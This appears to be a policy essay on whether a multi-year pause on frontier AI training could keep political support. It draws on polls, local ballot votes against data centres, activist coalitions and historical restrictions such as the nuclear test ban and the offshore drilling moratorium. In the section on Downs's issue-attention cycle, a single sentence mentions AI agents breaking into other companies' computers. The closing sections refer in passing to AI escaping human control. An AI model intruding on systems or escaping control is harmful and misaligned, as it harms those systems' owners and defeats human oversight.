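| Navigator, 2026 | Whether people named AI as a priority | 21%, up from 7% |
| Shor, autumn | AI's importance beside 38 other issues | 22nd |
| Punchbowl News, spring | Whether senior congressional staff expected it to be in voters' top three | 6% |
| NBC poll, October | The single most important issue facing the country | 3% |

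These results can all be true. Voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues major, whereas voters in the October poll could name only one. If the exit poll had asked about ten issues and the average voter had called six of them crucial or major, the average issue would have scored 60 per cent, and 56 per cent would be slightly below average. The 56 per cent shows that most voters had noticed the subject and disliked something about it, but not that they would have changed their vote over it.

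Press reports don't even make clear what the exit poll asked about. Nazzaro and Frazin mention only data centres, while Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* says the question covered both AI and data centres. Someone angry about an electricity bill and someone afraid of extinction could have given the same answer.

CBS's exit poll also found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but it adds little independent support. NBC and CBS probably reported the same interviews, because the polling company SSRS had begun running voter surveys for the national news organisations the year before (SSRS, 2025). When voters had to choose one issue, they most often chose the economy, followed by democracy (CBS News, 2026).

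How people vote is better evidence of how much an issue matters to them than what they tell pollsters. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Reason notes that Democrats who advertised about data centres tended to do worse than those who did not. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centres too, so Democrats could draw little contrast with them on the issue. Another explanation may be that candidates in harder races advertised more about data centres.

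Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey in which opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and background. But people often adopt their party's position on a new issue, so some of these voters may have come to oppose data centres because they were Democrats.

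### What polls on a pause leave out

Thezvi repeats a claim that nearly eight in ten Americans favour slowing or stopping AI development. The claim came from a social media post by Polymarket, a betting site, which did not name the pollster. The figure also combines two very different policies, slowing and stopping. It would include a person who wants companies to spend another month on testing, though that person is asking for a guardrail.

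Polls that asked about a pause itself found less support. In 2023, soon after the Future of Life Institute's letter, the research organisation Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults and estimated that 51 per cent of the public supported a pause on AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. YouGov polls from about the same time, using different wordings, put support at 58 to 61 per cent. Support would probably be higher now, but neither pollster asked about a compulsory halt lasting years.

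Few polls mention a policy's drawbacks. In a 2025 Gallup survey that did, 80 per cent of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9 per cent preferred to go as fast as possible. Shor also found large majorities in both parties for immediate government action on AI, even after reminding people of the risk from China. This suggests that support holds up against at least a mild counterargument. But "rules" and "action" could both mean guardrails, and slower development does not sound like a drawback to people who already think AI is moving too fast.

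A better test would tell a random half of respondents only that the government might ban the training of more capable models for five years, and tell the other half that the ban could also delay new medicines and reduce the value of their pensions. If support was 60 per cent in the first half and 45 per cent in the second, a quarter of the apparent supporters would be people who had not considered these drawbacks. Companies subject to a pause would spend heavily on telling them.

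### Downs's five stages

The economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how public attention fades in *Up and Down With Ecology* (1972), an essay about the American environmental movement. He called the pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages:

1. A serious problem exists, and experts or campaigners are alarmed, but most people ignore it.
2. A dramatic event makes the public notice. People are frightened, and also confident that society can solve the problem if it tries.
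3. People learn what a solution would cost, in money and in the sacrifices that some groups would have to make. They also see that some of those groups benefit from the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people are discouraged, others feel threatened by the solution, and others are bored. A new issue is usually entering its own second stage by then.
5. The issue gets only occasional attention, but the agencies and programmes that government created in the second stage often survive and keep having some effect.

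Downs expected this cycle only for issues where a minority suffers much more from the problem than most people do, where the arrangements behind the problem benefit a majority or a powerful few, and where the problem is not exciting enough to hold attention by itself. AI fits the second condition well, since half of Americans say it is good for them. It fits the third less well while AI agents keep breaking into other companies' computers.

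Later studies support parts of the theory. B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) compared public concern in Gallup polls with records of when the American government created, reorganised and closed agencies. It broadly found the peaks that Downs described, and government activity usually peaked at the same time as public attention or later. Katherine McComas and James Shanahan (1999) found a similar rise and fall in American newspaper coverage of climate change between 1980 and 1995. Stories about danger were prominent as coverage rose, and the economic cost of a solution got more attention later, much as in Downs's third stage.

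Other research shows that the decline is not inevitable. The sociologist Riley Dunlap found that American concern about the environment fell in the 1970s but remained substantial, and reached new highs by 1990. Dominique Brossard and colleagues (2004) compared *Le Monde* with *The New York Times* and found that French coverage of climate change did not follow the American cycle. Attention therefore seems to depend on how a country's press works as well as on the issue.

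### Attention when nothing happens

A pause would be unusually vulnerable in Downs's fourth stage because voters could not see it succeed. After a clean-air law, people can see that the sky is clearer, and officials can publish measurements of soot. If a pause prevented a disaster, voters would see only the same chatbots as the year before. They could conclude just as easily that the danger was exaggerated as that the law worked.

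Attention to AI also rose very fast in 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation, and it could fall as quickly. Pollution could revive concern about the environment when it faded, but a pause would prevent some of the events that might revive concern about AI.

The fifth stage is more encouraging. If Congress had set up an agency to enforce the pause while people were frightened, the agency could remain after the fear faded, and opponents would need to pass a law to abolish it. Voters could go weeks without thinking about AI, as long as somebody told them when a repeal was under way and they were then angry enough for senators to fear them.

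Even a small share of voters could decide some races. In a state with three million voters, the 3 per cent who put AI data centres first would number 90,000. A senator who led by two percentage points, or 60,000 votes, would lose if just over a third of that group switched from the senator to the opponent. But if only 1 per cent still put the issue first in the fifth year, all 30,000 of them would have to switch just to tie the race. Many would already be voting against the senator, and others would stay loyal to their party.

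### What the neighbours stand to lose

People near a planned data centre have a large personal stake and a clear time to act. The developer usually needs permission to use the land, so residents know which meeting to attend and which officials to blame.

Data-centre neighbours also face problems that other users of AI do not. Cooling fans and backup generators make noise, and large sites take up farmland or open country. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which matters most in dry regions. Households further away can also end up with higher electricity bills, because a utility that builds power lines or plants for a data centre normally recovers the expense from all its customers.

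Suppose a data centre lowers the value of 500 nearby homes by $20,000 each and adds $60 a year to the bills of a million electricity customers. The customers lose $60 million a year in total, far more than the neighbours' one-off loss of $10 million. But by Olson's reasoning, the neighbours are much more likely to organise, because a household will give up several evenings to protect $20,000 but almost none to save $60 a year.

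Electricity customers can still act as voters. Georgia elects the commission that regulates its main electric utility, and in November 2025 two Democrats, including Peter Hubbard, won seats on it. These were the party's first victories in statewide races for state office in nearly two decades. Hubbard says in Mother Jones' *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) that affordability was voters' main concern and data centres were "a very close second".

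In the August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 per cent opposed a data centre in their community. When asked for reasons in their own words, 28 per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs, while 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or its industry. Even if everyone in that last group wanted a pause, which is unlikely, they would be only about one in eight.

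British evidence is similar. In a randomised trial with 3,467 adults, the Social Change Lab, a research group, found that people were most willing to act after reading about AI's environmental harms and least willing after reading about human extinction. On an index with environmental harms set at 100, human extinction scored 14.

### The votes of November 2026

On 3 November, 43 American cities voted to restrict data centres, according to Bloomberg's count in NDTV Profit. Other counts differ slightly, and some include proposals to permit data centres, which voters mostly rejected. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) found 41 local measures in ten states, and voters favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consultancy that counted 44 restrictions, 21 of them in Ohio. For the whole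 year, 46 of 47 decided measures went against the industry, according to Ballotpedia figures in Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026).

The exception was Harwood, a town of fewer than a thousand people in North Dakota. Its voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the local government could approve large industrial projects.

Citizens, rather than officials, started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The campaign group Data Center Resistance gave the magazine an estimate that technology companies and their allies had outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. Even if the ratio were much smaller, the results would be remarkable. Outside groups struggle to persuade residents that they won't hear a nearby data centre, however much they spend.

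Urbana and Hubbard in Ohio banned data centres outright, with 76 and 77 per cent of the vote, but many other measures only cap a site's power demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. Mother Jones therefore overstates the results when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned data centres or halted planned ones. The caps would keep out the largest training centres, since a one-gigawatt site needs 40 times as much power as they typically allow, but they would not stop a company from building one in another county.

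The effect of local opposition on construction is disputed. Data Center Watch, a project run by an AI security company, found that local opposition had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025. One $17 billion project near Atlanta made up about a sixth of that total, and the county had suspended data centre development there for only 180 days. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three projects. Their combined capacity is 2.3 gigawatts, about 6 per cent of the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to bring online by 2027. Data Center Watch's total probably looks much larger because it includes projects that opponents stalled without a formal ban.

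State politicians have noticed that data centres matter to voters. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) says the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all taken hard lines on data centres. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised a moratorium after the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had said the state would stop issuing permits. The advocacy group Public Citizen found that the state was still issuing some permits, and Texas then shut down its automatic permit system. Under a national pause, people would similarly need to check that the government was keeping its promises.

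### How Tucson stopped a data centre

The campaign against Project Blue, outside Tucson, Arizona, shows the power of neighbours and its limits. In June 2025 the county agreed to sell about 290 acres to the developer Beale Infrastructure. Officials had signed confidentiality agreements, so residents learned only later, from documents local journalists obtained, that the intended user was Amazon Web Services.

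The developer wanted the city to annex the land, which would have given the site access to city water. This gave opponents a decision they could try to block. They formed the No Desert Data Center Coalition, questioned how much water and power the project would use, and turned up in large numbers at public meetings. On 6 August the city council voted unanimously not to proceed with the annexation.

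Beale then redesigned the project to use air cooling, which needs far less water, and pursued it on county land outside the city. In December, state regulators approved an electricity contract for the site. The residents had forced the developer to change the part of the project they had the most power over, but they had not stopped it. Many still opposed the new version because of its electricity use. Other local complaints could also lead to a redesign, a payment or a different site, but none of these would reduce the number of models that companies train.

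### Would neighbours stay through a pause?

A pause that stopped most data centre construction would remove the reason for many local campaigns. Someone who joined to save the field behind her house would have no particular reason to lobby a senator once the developer had left. She might return if a repeal bill revived the project, but by the fifth year she could have moved, or the developer could have chosen another town.

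Construction would more likely continue, because companies also need data centres to run existing models and for ordinary computing. Suppose developers plan 100 sites, 30 for training frontier models and 70 for other uses. A pause that cancelled the 30 would leave 70 communities with the same dispute. If companies then sold so much more access to existing models that the other uses needed 40 per cent more sites, developers would build 98, and residents would hardly notice a difference.

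In that case the local groups would stay active, but they might care little about the pause. They would want limits on data-centre construction, which lawmakers could provide without restricting AI training. Some might see the pause as a broken promise if its supporters had told them it would stop construction.

Owners of existing data centres could gain from a ban on new ones in the next county. The National Law Review notes that local limits can raise the value of sites that already have permission and power, because they face less new competition. But a national pause on training would reduce demand for the owners' computers, so they would probably oppose it.

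Some local restrictions could last longer than the campaigns that won them. One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The ban will stay in force even if residents stop attending meetings, because a company that wants it lifted must persuade the people who voted for it. Congress can't give a national pause the same protection, since it can repeal any ordinary federal law by passing another.

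## Can groups with different demands defend the same pause?

A senator voting on whether to end a pause might hear from activists, unions, publishers and people who live near data centres. Together these groups would have money, members and voters in most states, but this would help the pause only if they all asked the senator to keep it. So far, they have cooperated mainly by signing statements, only some of which call for any kind of halt. Most of the organisations that signed could get what they want most from a separate deal.

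### What the joint statements ask for

The shortest and strictest text is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that doing so is safe and "strong public buy-in". By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The first signers included Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

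A ban on these terms has no expiry date, so its supporters would not have to win a renewal vote. But the statement doesn't specify who decides whether scientists agree, or how much public support counts as strong. In the third year of a ban, companies could produce a letter from 500 scientists and a favourable poll, and the ban's supporters would have to argue that these were not enough.

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) repeats the ban and its two conditions as one of 33 principles. Most of the others are guardrails, such as labels on AI-generated content and legal liability for developers. One would forbid AI designed to improve itself autonomously, which could rule out some frontier research. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the declaration's supporters, who include unions, PauseAI, and conservative and religious groups such as the Institute for Family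 Studies and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so an organisation concerned about children using chatbots can sign without promising to fight for the ban. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own statement, whose eight policy demands include stronger bargaining rights, worker training and copyright protection, but not a halt.

The third text is *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 letter by AI company staff. Thezvi reproduces it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. The signers ask the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. They do not ask anyone to stop or pause, as The Decoder points out in *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

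In September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws went a little further. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they called on frontier companies to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. The agreement would be voluntary, with no law to enforce it.

| Text | Who signed | Main demand | Does it commit signatories to a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
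| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 71,390 signatures, including scientists, politicians and celebrities | Ban on developing superintelligence | Yes, but only on superintelligence, until scientists agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Pro-human declaration, March 2026 | 313 organisations and about 900 prominent individuals | 33 principles, mostly guardrails | In spirit, through one principle with the same two conditions |
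| Staff letter, July 2026 | More than 1,200 AI company employees | Tools for slowing development later | No |
| State lawmakers' letter, September 2026 | Lead authors of three state AI laws | Immediate agreement between companies on pace | No |

The two texts that mention a halt are not independent signs of broad support, because the Future of Life Institute organised both and several people signed both, including Bannon, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to President Obama.

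### The Pro-Human AI Coalition

The Pro-Human AI Coalition is separate from the declaration, although the Future of Life Institute also helped found it. It has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including AI Safety Asia, the AI Whistleblowers Initiative and Washington think tanks such as the Atlantic Council. The institute sits on the coalition's steering committee with the Canadian AI research centre Mila, the philanthropic organisation Omidyar Network, the consultancy Ergo Impact, and Project Liberty, which the businessman Frank McCourt founded.

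The coalition has five areas of work:

- coordinating AI policy across states, countries and international bodies
- designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair
- working with countries other than the United States and China
- testing messages that move people from concern to action
- creating demand for better AI products.

None of these is a campaign for a halt, and two of them involve building or selling AI. The coalition could still help a pause, because its members share staff and get used to working together. But a think tank that joined to coordinate policy has not agreed to spend five years defending a ban on training.

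### Where the groups disagree

Groups that worry about extinction and groups that worry about present harms have disagreed since at least 2023. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe how researchers in AI ethics criticised that year's pause letter for emphasising speculative risks over harms the industry was already causing. During a pause, a teenager could still form an unhealthy attachment to an existing chatbot, and an employer could still use biased software to reject applicants. People who campaign against these harms would want limits on existing models, which defenders of the pause might resist for fear of giving companies and ordinary users another reason to want the law repealed.

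Relations have improved since 2023, at least in Britain. Frieda Lurken, who co-founded both Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, told Transformer at the February march in London that campaigners did not have to choose between the two sets of concerns. But people who march together can have very different aims. One musician there wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. The government could run such a scheme without limiting training.

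Direct action has caused more lasting divisions. According to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI says that Stop AI began because PauseAI's leaders would not let Stop AI's founders take illegal direct action. Stop AI protesters have since disrupted an effective altruism conference and shouted at an event with Bengio, who would be an ally in any campaign for a halt. Pull the Plug also favours direct action, and its members interrupted a London dinner where an executive from the chip maker Nvidia was speaking, according to the *Guardian* report in Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*. PauseAI rejects such tactics but had marched with Pull the Plug in February, so disagreeing over methods doesn't always prevent cooperation.

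American groups also disagree about political parties. Gage says Public First wants both parties to take up AI safety, while the populist groups want Democrats to become the party that stands up to the industry. In Florida, Public First supported Scott Singer, a Republican, against Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported. A populist group might dislike Moskowitz's donors but still not want a Republican to take his seat.

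Guardrails Alliance has been willing to oppose a Democrat, though in a race with little risk to the party. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the group announced $1.2 million of spending against two Republicans and the Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Gomez's only opponent was a democratic socialist, so the adverts could not help a Republican win the seat. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* lists 23 Democrats whom Leading the Future's Democratic committee had funded or endorsed. Gomez was the only one Guardrails Alliance attacked in the general election.

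The threat to Democrats may grow. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reports that Guardrails Action, a progressive watchdog, warned politicians in October that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules. If such warnings worked mainly on Democrats, a pause could become a Democratic cause. Democratic senators might be able to block a repeal bill on their own, but a Republican president could still weaken the pause through appointments, which the Senate can confirm by a simple majority.

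Even people who fear catastrophe disagree about how far to go. Nate Soares, who wants an international halt, criticized the staff letter for "softpedaling", while thezvi thought a stronger letter would have lost too many signatures. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) says many people around her worry that AI will be over-regulated or that its development might never restart after a halt. She thinks both risks are small compared with the danger of doing too little. Supporters who fear a permanent halt would probably insist on an expiry date.

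### How opponents could split the coalition

A company does not need to persuade anyone that frontier AI is safe if it can give them something else they want. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* says that conservative critics tend to propose measures such as limiting children's access to chatbots and restricting data centre construction. A frontier company could accept age limits at little cost and continue training. Limits on data centres would cost it more, so it would probably offer the age limits first.

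A hypothetical example shows how different demands could end a pause. Fifty-six senators oppose repeal, and they need 41 votes to block it. Fourteen oppose repeal mainly to please authors and performers, 15 to please unions, and 27 because they fear a catastrophe. The pause costs AI companies $30 billion a year. Authors and performers would stop defending it in return for disclosure and $1 billion a year in licence fees, and unions would do so in return for a $5 billion annual fund for displaced workers. Campaigners who fear a catastrophe would accept nothing less than the pause.

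| Concession | Annual cost to companies | Senators lost | Senators still against repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 0 | 56 |
| Disclosure and licence fees | $1 billion | 14 | 42 |
| Fund for displaced workers | $5 billion | 15 | 27 |

The companies avoid a $30 billion loss by spending $6 billion a year. Nearly half of the original supporters still want the pause as much as before, but they can no longer protect it.

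The companies might pay even less, because after the first concession they need to win over only two more senators. At the same price per senator as the full fund, that would cost about $670 million a year. They could offer that money to one or two unions with influence in the right states and give the others nothing. Every union would know this, so each would have reason to settle before the rest. So even if all the unions preferred to keep the pause, they could help end it because each expected another to settle first.

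The companies would also have to convince the unions that they would keep their promises. Once the pause ended, they could lobby to cut the workers' fund, and the unions would have fewer allies to protect it. A sensible union would want the fund written into law before it stopped defending the pause. That would delay a deal, but would not prevent one if the law passed.

### What could hold a coalition together

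Shared staff would make secret deals harder. If the same people lobbied for authors, unions and safety campaigners, they would probably hear early about an offer to one group and could warn the others. The Future of Life Institute comes closest to this role. It has more than 35 staff and planned to spend up to $8 million on a campaign for AI rules in five states. But it provides much of the money and organisation behind the joint statements, so the coalition would weaken if the institute ran out of money or changed its priorities.

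Groups that expect to need each other again also have more to lose by leaving an alliance. Suppose a union can get $10 million for retraining its members if it abandons the pause, but will lose its allies' help on other issues, worth $3 million a year. If the alliance has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, the future help is worth $3 million × 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or $12 million, and the union should stay. If the chance is 70 per cent, the help is worth only $7 million and the union should take the money. Joint campaigns on child safety or workers' rights could therefore help a pause by making the alliance more likely to last.

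The best protection against companies buying off groups separately would be a demand they can't meet for one group alone. Companies can pay authors without paying drivers, but they can't protect only one union from an AI system that escapes human control. Groups would be much harder to buy off if they came to see catastrophe as a threat to their own members.

Lawmakers could also tie other demands to the pause. For example, every large data centre might need a single permit covering its electricity use, its training data and the capabilities of the models trained there. Neighbours, publishers and safety campaigners would then all have reason to defend the inspectors who enforce it. Opponents could try to split the permit into three by amendment, but all three groups would at least know that their coalition was under attack.

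### Would any business profit from a pause?

A coalition can also last because somebody makes money from the law it defends. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this in 1983 with American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to keep them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported the bans because they made money when legal shops had to close. Yandle argued that regulation tends to last when it has both kinds of support.

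The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies his "Bootleggers and Baptists" model to AI regulation. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers, because compliance costs fall most heavily on smaller firms. If testing cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it, while one with $100 million would spend 20 per cent. The argument is plausible for guardrails, because the large company could keep improving its models under them, which it could not do under a pause.

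Whether a large company could profit from a pause depends partly on how lawmakers write it. If everyone had to stop training, the leading companies would stay ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, expects that whoever has the strongest model would then dominate the market. He estimates in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. But if the law capped all models at the level of the best existing one, Bellamy's institute could catch up. Under a five-year cap, it might have more than four years to sell a model as good as the leaders'.

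A full stop would also save the leading companies money. Suppose a company has $30 billion in annual revenue and spends $15 billion on running its models and $20 billion on training new ones, so it loses $5 billion a year. If it stopped training and kept its customers, it would make $15 billion a year. But investors who had valued it at $800 billion because they hoped for rapid growth might then value it at only 20 times its profit, or $300 billion, and its owners would lose most of their investment.

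Recent events partly fit Yandle's model. WKAR reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI all say they support some form of slowdown, while the smaller firms Perplexity and Cohere suspect the leading companies of protecting their position. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they illegally agreed to slow development. A compulsory pause would largely avoid that legal problem, because the companies would be obeying a law. But the leading companies' support for a slowdown whose terms they help set is weak evidence that they would defend a pause lasting years. As R Street acknowledges, company leaders may also sincerely share the campaigners' concerns.

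Firms that inspect data centres or make monitoring equipment would have a clearer commercial interest in keeping a pause, because they would lose part of their business if the law were repealed. That could make them useful bootleggers, but their profits would be tiny compared with what AI companies could gain from repeal, and many could also sell their services under guardrails.

### AI company staff

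AI company staff are the only group here who want the option of a slowdown and whose own jobs it would change. According to statistics quoted by thezvi, which use employee numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff signed *Pacing the Frontier* by the evening it came out, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind combined. The signers were unusually senior, and included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. In a copy of the list from the same day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), 267 of the 1,134 signers were anonymous.

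The letter's signers had widely different opinions on an actual halt. Vie McCoy of OpenAI wrote that she was "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to prevent a permanent pause. Her colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Both could sign because the letter asked only for preparation. A law that stopped training would put signers like these on opposite sides.

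Staff at AI labs have a reason to prefer a law to voluntary restraint. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that no company believes it can risk slowing down alone. A worried researcher may therefore keep training models as fast as possible while hoping the government will make everyone stop.

A pause would affect employees unevenly. People who train new models would lose their main task, while those who run existing models, secure them or study their safety could continue working. Almost anyone with shares would have a financial reason to support repeal. Some engineers might take jobs with the agency that enforced the pause, which would give them a direct interest in keeping it.

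By the fifth year of the pause, many of the 2026 signers would have left, and their employers would have hired people who had never trained a frontier model. The worried employees who remained could still help the pause, perhaps more than a thousand signatures would, if even one engineer were willing to report a forbidden model being trained in secret, since they might be the first to know about it.

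## Who kept defending earlier technology restrictions?

Four earlier technology restrictions show who keeps defending a restriction after the first alarm has passed: the 1963 ban on most nuclear tests, the American moratorium on offshore drilling, Europe's halt on approving genetically modified (GM) crops, and the worldwide moratorium on commercial whaling. Ten years after they began, the drilling, GM and whaling restrictions, or the national bans that followed them, still had active defenders, many of whom earned money from clean beaches, organic food or live whales. The test ban had hardly any active defenders by then, but it is still in force and the drilling moratorium is not. A financial stake therefore explains who kept defending the restrictions better than it explains which restrictions survived.

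People remember these four cases partly because they lasted, so the cases probably make restrictions look more durable than most are. In 1974, for example, leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Within two years the American government had replaced the halt with safety guidelines, so no one had to defend it a decade later.

### The test ban and the movement that vanished

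The Partial Test Ban Treaty stopped its members from testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space or under water, but let them continue underground. Much of its support came from fear of fallout. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, began to appear in American wheat and milk. By the end of that year 77 per cent of Americans wanted to extend a temporary halt in testing, according to the historical essay *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984). The best-known campaign group, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), drew thousands to a rally in New York in 1960. Women Strike for Peace, which began a year later, soon brought out 50,000 women in 60 cities.

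The movement fell apart soon after it won. In 1959, 64 per cent of Americans named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem. By 1965 the figure was 16 per cent, and soon the subject disappeared from the list. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded. SANE survived by shifting its focus to other issues. At its July 1966 board meeting, nuclear disarmament was ninth on an agenda otherwise devoted to the Vietnam War and related matters, and in 1969 the group dropped the word "Nuclear" from its name.

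The danger remained. The United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, some with weapons 50 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. Both superpowers also kept building missiles.

Boyer looks for causes that changed in about 1963, which leads him to doubt two popular explanations. People may well have suppressed thoughts of nuclear war because they found them unbearable, and arms manufacturers had an obvious interest in a calm public. But both things were also true in the 1950s, when the movement was growing. He gives more weight to five developments:

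- Treaties and better relations with the Soviet Union made war seem less likely.
- Underground tests gave television nothing to film and no longer dominated the news.
- Publicity for nuclear power gave the atom a kinder image.
- Nuclear strategy became so technical that ordinary citizens could hardly follow it.
- The Vietnam War, and the student radicalism that grew up with it, took the activists.

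Much of this could happen again during an AI pause, as Downs's cycle would predict. According to Boyer's account, a movement can also lose its activists to another cause without any of them changing their minds. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three national problems, 63 per cent mentioned Vietnam and 2 per cent the danger of nuclear war. A war or a recession in the third year of a pause could similarly draw activists away from PauseAI.

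The young radicals had another reason for leaving the subject alone. Boyer finds that Students for a Democratic Society, the main radical student organisation, thought the government's experts were rational enough to avoid a nuclear war and would manage the arms race themselves. An activist who trusted the agency enforcing a pause could likewise leave the work to it and move on to something that seemed more neglected.

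Those who stayed were mostly specialists. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* kept publishing. The Council for a Livable World, which the physicist Leo Szilard had founded in 1962, kept raising money for Senate candidates who favoured arms control, and the Arms Control Association started in 1971. The American government had its own arms control agency and paid seismologists to tell underground explosions from earthquakes, using a network of about 120 stations around the world. These people had salaries, journals or careers that did not depend on rallies. They mostly worked on new treaties, since nobody was trying very hard to repeal the old one, and their field stayed so small that losing the MacArthur Foundation's funding half a century later damaged it.

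The general public did eventually return to disarmament activism. Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* describes a sharp decline from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and Boyer sees activism stirring again by the late 1970s. That is encouraging for a movement that can wait 15 years, as the core of women's activists in Taylor's study did, but a five-year pause would have ended long before the public returned.

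The treaty survived this neglect because it let its natural opponents continue much of their work. To win over the military and doubtful senators, President Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests and continued support for the weapons laboratories. A similar AI law would ban one training method but let companies reach the same capabilities by another. It might last for decades with few defenders, but only because it would do little to pause AI development.

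### Offshore drilling: 26 years of renewals

The drilling moratorium began with a disaster that people could see, a 1969 oil spill off Santa Barbara. The spill put at least 3.5 million gallons of crude into the sea and killed thousands of seabirds, according to KPBS's *Trump administration ratchets up its fight to get more oil flowing* (2026). California then stopped granting new leases in its own waters, which reach three nautical miles from the shore. The federal government controls the seabed further out, and from the 1982 budget onwards Congress barred the Department of the Interior from spending money on leasing in certain areas. Congress had to renew this ban every year.

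Members of Congress from coastal states did much to defend the ban on offshore drilling. A *Chronology of Moratoria on Offshore Drilling* from the Office of Congressman Gene Taylor records that almost every member from California, in both parties, supported the first ban, and that a Republican Senate passed it. Members from other states then asked for the same protection. The ban expanded to New Jersey in its second year, and to Florida's Gulf coast and Georges Bank, a rich fishing ground off New England, in its third. By 1990 it covered 84 million acres, up from 35 million in 1983, according to *Outer Continental Shelf Moratoria on Oil and Gas Development* (Hagerty, 2010). Each extension gave another state's politicians a reason to vote for the whole ban.

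California's coastal counties also paid for a full-time campaigner. In 1980 Santa Cruz County hired Richard Charter, a graphic designer, to bring the counties together against drilling, and he stayed in the job for nearly 25 years. Lookout Santa Cruz reports that he lobbied in Washington, and once brought a giant postcard of the Californian coast, with the words "Save the Kansas Coast", to a congressman from landlocked Kansas.

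Charter's salary shows a way around free riding that AI campaigners lack. A county can pay a lobbyist with tax money, so even a hotel owner who never donates to an environmental group contributes. The unions Olson described solved the problem with compulsory dues. Some cities now restrict data centres, but no local government employs a lobbyist to seek a national pause on AI training, and few could easily explain to taxpayers why their town should pay for one.

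The offshore drilling ban still had defenders after ten years, including some whose party was friendly to oil companies. When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, Californian Republicans promised voters no new rigs off their coast. One of them, Frank Riggs, introduced a bill to make the ban permanent, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Environmental activists, who had failed to get a permanent ban from Democrats, gave the bill little chance. It failed, and the yearly votes on the ban continued.

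Coastal tourism helps explain this loyalty. A hotel needs clean beaches whatever its owner thinks about oil or climate change. In 2008 a Florida senator defended the ban by pointing to the state's $65 billion tourism economy. Businesses still make this argument. In Good Times' *Panetta Vows to Fight Central Coast Offshore Drilling Plans*, the head of a property company on Monterey's waterfront joins environmental groups in warning that a spill would hurt an industry with 6.3 million visitors a year.

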